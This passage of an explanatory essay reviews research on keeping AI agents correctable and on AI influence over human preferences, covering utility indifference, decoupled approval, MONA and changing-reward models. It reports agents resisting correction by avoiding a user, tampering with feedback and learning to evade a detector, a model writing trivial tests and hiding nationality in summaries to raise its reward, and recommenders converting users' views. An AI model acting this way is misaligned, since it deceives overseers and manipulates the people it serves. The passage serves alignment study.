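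An indifferent agent also does not prepare for its new goal. Armstrong proves that it will plan as if its present goal were permanent. If it can gain 4 units of u now or 5 tomorrow, and its goal will change tonight, it waits for the 5 even though it will no longer want them by then.

Armstrong also summarizes several objections from *Corrigibility*, his 2015 paper with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Since v has no weight before the change, the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. It may have no reason to maintain the equipment that updates its values, and it could build other agents that lack the updating component. Armstrong thought a small adjustment might fix some of these problems, but he regarded the first as a consequence of indifference itself. The original off-button design has the same limitation, since an AI might take the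 button apart for raw materials.

Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the compensation is unstable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose in expectation. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of v, say 99%, so that the agent has a small incentive to keep the compensation. But this also restores 1% of its motive to steer. If banking is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1, the child would accept a loss of up to 0.09 to become a banker. That may be tolerable, but the motive grows with the difference between the objectives.

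### Removing the path from action to reward

Everitt and colleagues compare several designs using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it can affect. However capable an agent is, it can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Such a path makes this motive possible but doesn't guarantee it.

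In one design, the agent judges every plan by its current reward function. This removes the simplest motive for tampering, since changing the reward function would not make its current plans score any higher. But the agent's behaviour still depends on how it thinks about its later self. In one rocks-and-diamonds world, the agent's reward function wrongly favours rocks, and the agent gets the correct function if it steps on the user's square. An agent that foresees this change walks around the user and keeps collecting rocks, much as the naive agent in Cake or Death refuses to ask.

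The alternative is an agent that plans as if it would always follow its present function. It has no reason to avoid the user or to seek the user out. In the example, it receives the correction and collects diamonds, but only because the user's square is on its way. If the user had stood a few squares to one side, it would have gone straight to the rocks. This design may be fairly easy to build, because Q-learning, a standard method, may already ignore changes to the agent's function. It suits people who want to correct an agent themselves and don't need the agent to ask.

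Another design treats everything the user says as evidence about a fixed objective that the agent never observes directly. Assistance games take this approach, which makes the learning process uninfluenceable. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's only possible motive for influencing what the user says is to make it more informative about the objective.

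Their proof needs three assumptions, and each can fail in a recognizable way:

- The user's feedback affects the world only through what the agent does. If other people can see it too, the agent might try to obtain feedback that makes it look cooperative.
- The feedback is informative only about the objective. If the way a user corrects the agent also reveals how a machine works, the agent might provoke a correction to learn about the machine.
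- The reward depends on what happens in the world and not on the feedback itself. Training that treats a user's thumbs-up as the reward breaks this assumption directly.

Even when the assumptions hold, the agent needs a rule for how strongly each kind of feedback supports each objective. It can't learn this rule from experience, because it never sees the true objective to check its conclusions against. Designers must supply the rule, usually by deriving it from how a reasonably rational person would behave. A rule derived this way doesn't cover feedback the agent has interfered with. If the housekeeping machine plays a recording of the wife saying "tidy", a good rule leaves the machine's opinion at 50%, but a rule that considers only the words might raise it to 80%. A poor rule could also make the agent dismiss a real correction as uninformative.

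An agent's motive to ask can also be too strong. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Such an agent would be seeking the truth about the right objective, but its designers would still have to find a way to tell it beforehand that people dislike interrogation.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of these designs. The agent would learn about a fixed objective from evidence, but plan as if nobody would ever change its learning process. It would then ask useful questions without resisting attempts to replace that process. If its learning went wrong, the user could install a process that always returned the current reward function, and correct that function by hand. This seems the most promising of the theoretical designs, because it doesn't rely on the designers getting the rule for interpreting feedback right the first time. But they left practical,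 scalable versions of these designs to future work.

### Asking about one action while taking another

In approval-based training, a supervisor scores each action for its overall desirability, including its likely long-term effects. The agent learns to choose the highest-scoring action at each step rather than work out its objective.

This alone doesn't prevent steering, because an action can change its own score. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) therefore have the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The agent takes one action and the supervisor scores the other. Training uses only that score.

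To see why this works, suppose the supervisor gives honest work a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. In ordinary training, tampering earns 10 and work earns 1, so the agent learns to tamper. Now let p be the probability that the action the agent carries out is tampering. Under decoupled approval, the average scores are:

> Question about work: 1 + 10p
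>
> Question about tampering: 0 + 10p

Tampering raises both scores equally, so work is always ahead by 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that, for this kind of tampering, the average training update is the same as with honest feedback. The supervisor doesn't need to recognize tampering.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whatever the question was. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise only their own score. For example, a person might come to approve of flattery because the agent has flattered her. If tampering in the example adds 10 only to questions about tampering, its average score is 10p, where p is the fraction of the time the agent tampers, while work still gets 1. Training then favours tampering once the agent does it more than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method would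 still work if such actions were rare enough. The calculation supports this, but it also implies that such actions could reinforce themselves once they were common.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

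| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

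The last row suggests that about 6% of episodes involve accidental contact with the blocks, so the best decoupled agent had no visible tendency to tamper. Approval alone prevented much of the tampering. Agents trained on approval without decoupling tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

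Penalizing detected tampering can teach an agent to evade detection. The detector worked almost perfectly on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent that had learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered without being caught in 46% of episodes.

These results depend on an unusually good supervisor. The approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task using true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carried out, which may be harder than judging those it did.

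### Looking one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a related idea to language models. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its reward now plus all the rewards it can expect later. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

> Ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps
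>
> MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's estimate of how much this step will help later

The housekeeping machine can choose its objective by choosing whom to ask. Ordinary training rewards it for asking the wife, since that lets it earn more points later. With MONA, those later points don't affect how it learns to make this choice, so it asks whomever the overseer thinks it should. The overseer can also approve of asking both people, or of asking nobody when the answer is obvious.

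In one experiment that closely resembles this, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A separate model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made its second task easy. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on good tests it hadn't seen. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on the unseen tests. Both methods used the same scoring for each step, so the difference came from how far ahead each method counted rewards.

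In another experiment, the model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then made decisions from its own summaries. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the stated nationality didn't affect the model's decisions, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

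The overseer must base approval on whether a step seems sensible, without rewarding it for having worked. When Farquhar and colleagues instead scored each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result, the model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy.

An agent trained with MONA therefore learns only plans that make sense to the overseer. This excludes harmful plans, but also brilliant ones, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

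MONA also does nothing about cheating within a single step. A chatbot that gets an immediate good rating for flattering a user will still learn to flatter. Of the behaviours Williams and colleagues found, MONA should discourage leaving out risks to get better ratings later, but not lying about a failed booking to get a good rating at once. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still gain by misleading whoever gives the approval, and they recommend combining MONA with better methods of supervision.

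### How the proposals compare

According to Good's theorem, a question is worth exactly as much as the agent expects the answer to improve its decisions. Only designs that tie the objective to a fixed fact give the agent this motive for asking. Approval-based methods have much better experimental support, but an agent trained with them asks because a supervisor approves of asking, so its questions can be no better than the supervisor's judgment.

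| Proposal | Removes the motive to steer? | Keeps the motive to ask? | Aims at the right objective? | Can it be built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unriggability or simple conservation of expected ethics | Only on average; allows the chess swap | Not always, if an answer combines values and facts | No guarantee | Yes, by a correction that can distort the objective |
| Conservation given any fact | Yes, for the facts it covers | Yes | No guarantee | Only with a list of facts that the agent can't affect |
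| Counterfactual learning | Yes | Yes, if the default policy asks | As well as the default does | In small worlds; needs a good causal model |
| Compensation for changed goals | Yes, but the agent may change its later goal for a tiny gain now | No | Depends on who sends the signal | The formula is simple but hard to keep in place |
| Current reward function, foreseeing changes | No; it resists correction | No | Only if the function is already right | Yes |
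| Current reward function, ignoring changes | Yes | No | Depends on people's corrections | Probably, with standard methods |
| Feedback as evidence about a fixed objective | Yes, under three assumptions | Yes, perhaps too strongly | Only with a good rule for reading feedback | Difficult beyond simple cases |
| Decoupled approval | Yes, if tampering raises all scores equally | Only if the supervisor approves of asking | As well as the supervisor judges | Yes, in a simulated 3D world |
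| MONA | Between steps, not within one | Only if the overseer approves of asking | As well as the overseer can foresee | Yes, with language models on two-step tasks |

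## What if the agent can change what the person wants?

An agent that can change what a person wants can ask honest questions, accept every answer and still end up with the goal that is easiest to achieve. The housekeeping machine could spend a month making the wife comfortable with clutter, then ask her whether to tidy the papers. She would truthfully say no. Tying the machine's objective to what she wants doesn't prevent this, because the machine can change what she wants.

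### Preferences as part of a changing world

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover such cases. The standard model has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. Their version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the world. A course of action then scores:

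> The sum over steps of R_θ(state, action, next state)

The model leaves open which θ to use at each step. In their main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and leaving him alone turns him back. The two versions of Bob score the same action very differently:

| Each day the recommender | Score by original Bob | Score by converted Bob |
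|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 10 | -100 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories | -100 | 100 |

Suppose this goes on for five days. Leaving Bob alone is worth 50 by his original preferences. Showing him conspiracy theories every day is worth -500 by those preferences and 500 by his new ones. If we score each day by the preferences he has that day, the first day scores -100 and the other four score 100 each, for a total of 300. A recommender that maximizes this total will convert Bob, because a day can score 100 once he is converted but at most 10 before that.

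Treating the correct objective as another feature of the state worked earlier because each state had only one correct objective. Adding θ to the state records which version of Bob exists on a given day, but it doesn't determine which version's score should count.

### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to this question. In one of their main examples, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI assistant can push him to become a poet or leave him alone.

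| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | What happens to Bob | What happens to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone | Becomes a poet |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had by then without the AI | Left alone | Becomes a poet |
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Converted | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, ignoring all later steps | Left alone | Becomes a poet |
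| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the AI may not change how they develop | Left alone | Left alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converted | Pushed to write until the last step |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | Left alone | Left alone |

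Using initial preferences as the standard prevents the agent from gaining by changing it, but can lock those preferences in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and convert him again if he loses interest. Retraining may not help, because he will ask for more of the same. The agent also satisfies Derek's original ambition by making him someone who is miserable. Natural shifts avoid some of this lock-in by following the preferences Bob would have developed anyway, much like the counterfactual defaults in the previous section. They don't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition.

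Using current preferences gives the agent a reason to make people easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a broad class of cases in which a person can switch permanently from one set of preferences to another. If the person's average reward could be higher after the switch than it could be before, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch, and in Bob's case planning three days ahead is enough.

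Planning less far ahead removes that reason to change what users want, but it can give a recommender a reason to show them clickbait. Clickbait increases engagement at first but later makes users distrust the recommender, so it is worthwhile only over a short planning horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

The agent has the most freedom to change what Bob wants when it judges outcomes by his final preferences. It would convert Bob even if it had only one day, because the converted Bob would look back on that day with approval.

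ParetoUD is the most cautious attempt to take every version of the person into account. It allows a policy only if each version rates it at least as highly as having no AI. From those policies, it picks one where no other allowed policy would be better for one version without being worse for another. By original Bob's ratings, showing him conspiracy theories for even one day lowers the total by 110, so the recommender must leave him alone.

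This caution is a problem when the influence might be good. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but when she is energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. The numbers are the same as in Bob's table, so any rule that prevents the agent from influencing Bob because of those numbers also prevents the trainer from nudging Diana.

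ParetoUD can also permit influence that looks doubtful. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, and he scores this outcome at -1. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he wants three and drinks two. By his old preferences, this new outcome scores 0, but by his new, anxious ones it scores -5. ParetoUD still allows the influence because Charlie would rather drink two units than one under either set of preferences. It compares outcomes under each set separately, but doesn't check whether he is better off becoming anxious.

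A compromise would be to take a weighted average of the scores, though someone would still have to choose the weights. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites Pettigrew's proposal that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of the values of her past, present and future selves. With a simple weighted average of the two Bobs' scores, the recommender leaves Bob alone only if his original preferences get more than about 65% of the weight.

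Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. They suspect that no definition of the best policy will work in every situation, but they are hopeful that AI can make acceptable trade-offs, since people often help one another well without such a definition. Their examples are tiny and use invented scores, but they are enough to show that each objective can fail.

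### What can honest inquiry still mean?

Even when an agent has no fixed objective to discover, we can ask it to report accurately what a person wants now, to avoid pushing her toward preferences that are easier to satisfy, and to change what she wants only in ways she would endorse, though each of these is harder than it sounds.

An accurate report has to be up to date. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests models on generated conversations in which events in a user's life change her preferences. An assistant might correctly remember that she once asked for Socratic answers but miss that she no longer wants them. The results show that current models track such changes poorly.

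A new answer doesn't always mean a new preference. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. When the same case came up again, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case was hard. Some seemed to settle on a simpler rule, while others varied more randomly. An agent should follow a real change of mind and ignore a lapse of attention, but it may not be able to tell them apart from the answers alone.

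An agent can also use random variation in a person's answers to steer the answer it gets. Suppose the wife says "tidy" 80% of the time and "leave them" 20% of the time, depending on her mood. If her moods are independent each time, a machine that asks up to five times and stops when it hears "leave them" has a 67% chance of getting that answer. The machine reports her words accurately each time, but by choosing when to stop, it misrepresents what she usually says.

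The machine also can't avoid influence by only asking questions. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people often form preferences while being asked about them. For example, people like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses this by having a language model guide people through a dialogue that turns vague values into specific preferences. The dialogue may give better answers than a quick survey, but the model's questions help produce those answers. An honest agent can at least avoid choosing wording to get the answer it finds easiest.

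The second requirement rules out what *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls preference laundering, in which a system appears to serve a user's wishes while shaping them to suit its own goals. One test is whether the agent would have acted the same way if the new preferences were no easier to satisfy than the old ones. The recommender that maximizes real-time reward fails because it would not have converted Bob if doing so brought no extra reward. But an agent can pass this test and still change what people want by accident.

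One experiment found evidence that AI can change what people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to versions of a Llama model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were warm and sought a relationship, while others were cold and formal. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap fell to 4 points by the twentieth. Yet the warm versions increased people's attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. Because the researchers set the warmth, the study shows that the influence is possible but doesn't show a model seeking it.

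### Would the person endorse the change?

A person's approval at the time is weak evidence that they would endorse something on reflection. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-ups than average. Some users sent personal messages the AI had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

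Waiting for the person's later judgment helps with this kind of regret. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how much a person would object to the whole course of events, based on her preferences at the end. On its own, this limit has the same flaw as final reward, because converted Bob objects to nothing, so they combine it with other limits. We could instead require approval both before and after the change. That would protect Bob, but tired Diana would again refuse the nudge.

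It might be better to ask Diana, on an ordinary evening when nobody is nudging her, whether she wants a trainer that sometimes overrides her mood. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent such a wish, because its reward functions don't score the change from one set of preferences to another. They suggest adding a way to score these changes. This would help people who have thought about how they want to change, though an agent could also try to influence those wishes.

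### Limits on how far preferences may move

Kanwal and Tran also propose bounded influence, which limits how far an AI may move a person's preferences from the path they would have taken under some baseline policy:

> Influence at time t = distance between [ her average preferences at t under the AI's policy ] and [ her average preferences at t under the baseline ]

The influence at each moment must stay below one limit, and the total over time below another. Suppose that without the machine, the wife's tolerance for clutter would stay at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the machine raises it by 0.05 a month for four months, its distance from 0.3 is 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and then 0.20. These distances add up to 0.5, so a total limit of 0.4 would forbid this.

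As written, the formula has two weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran intend the first limit to control the speed of change, but it limits how far she may be from the baseline at any moment, however gradually she got there. The formula also compares only averages. If the machine tosses a coin and moves her tolerance to either 0 or 0.6, the average is still 0.3 and the measured influence is zero. Unriggability has the same weakness, which is why it permits an agent to change what people want at random. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective does, would detect this influence.

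The harder objection is that someone must choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They admit that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination. It can also be unclear what no intervention means, since a recommender has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as no intervention, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Without this recommender, Bob might get conspiracy theories from another one.

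Keeping people close to their old preferences can also do harm. Tomašev and colleagues model an assistant that learns its user's values and, by acting on them persuasively, pulls her back toward what she used to value. At each step, the assistant's picture of her moves a fraction λ of the way toward her current values. She moves a fraction α toward that picture and a fraction w toward the values that suit her present circumstances. If circumstances change by v at every step, and we leave out social influence and random exploration, these rules imply that she ends up behind by:

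> Gap = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With v at 0.01 and w at 0.1, the gap is 0.1 if the assistant has no influence. If α is 0.2 and the assistant learns slowly, with λ at 0.05, the gap grows to 0.5. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces it to 0.14. The assistant holds her back unintentionally, by acting on an outdated estimate of what she wants. She may not notice, because in this model her trust depends on how well the assistant matches her, and she and the assistant can fall behind together.

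The model assumes that some values suit a given set of circumstances best, which is debatable, and Tomašev and colleagues tested it in simulations without human data. But it explains why a limit on influence shouldn't simply reward an assistant for keeping people as they are. The researchers also cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform what a person cares about. An assistant that held someone to their present values might keep them from ever having such experiences.

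### When the person has to steer the agent

People can also shape the evidence that an algorithm gets about them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users whose behaviour doesn't match their interests. A deliberate part of the mind decides whether to start something, and an impulsive part decides how long to continue. The algorithm's objective is to maximize the time users spend.

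One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but also likes a distracting singer. Suppose she listens to 10 songs when she plays the singer and 4 when she plays calm music. An algorithm that counts songs will recommend the singer unless she refuses more than 60% of the time, which brings the singer's average below 4 songs per recommendation. Each refusal means less enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm this way, while more short-sighted users get recommendations that serve the algorithm's objective.

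She may need considerable foresight, but a small signal that takes a little effort greatly reduces how much she needs. For instance, she could click an extra button that does nothing except show that she doesn't want this kind of music. This gives the algorithm evidence about her considered preference without making her stop listening. The model assumes that her interests stay fixed during a session and that the algorithm starts with accurate information about how users behave, so it applies more to misread preferences than to changing ones.

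*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) covers the other case, in which users sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their preferences from drifting. Much like the woman who avoided a medical test before a party, they refuse information because they distrust what they would want afterwards. Such defences work only for people who notice the influence and have the patience to resist it, so it seems fairer to put more of that burden on the designers.

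### Teaching also changes what people want

Some influence on preferences is legitimate, and sometimes it is the purpose of a system. A good teacher can make a student care about a subject that bored her, and a therapist may help someone want different things. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately, and that many people think they should. *The Value Change Problem* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. A ban on all influence would meet only the first of these requirements.

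As Carroll and colleagues point out, Bob's and Diana's cases have identical scores, so the difference between them must be something the scores don't measure. The most obvious candidate is how the change comes about.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a rule of this kind among its values for a model. The model may influence people through evidence, demonstration and sound argument, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or nudging them toward conclusions without telling them. Kanwal and Tran add that an AI should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. Bob's recommender would break that rule if the conspiracy theories were false, while Diana's trainer could follow it. The rule doesn't settle Derek's case, since he may know exactly what a poet's life is like and want it anyway.

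A rule about methods also has to cover what the agent leaves out. Suppose the machine truthfully tells the wife that sorting the papers would take all afternoon, and she decides she doesn't mind the mess. She has changed her mind on good evidence, and the machine's work has become easier. The influence is legitimate if the machine would also have told her about an unpaid bill in the pile.
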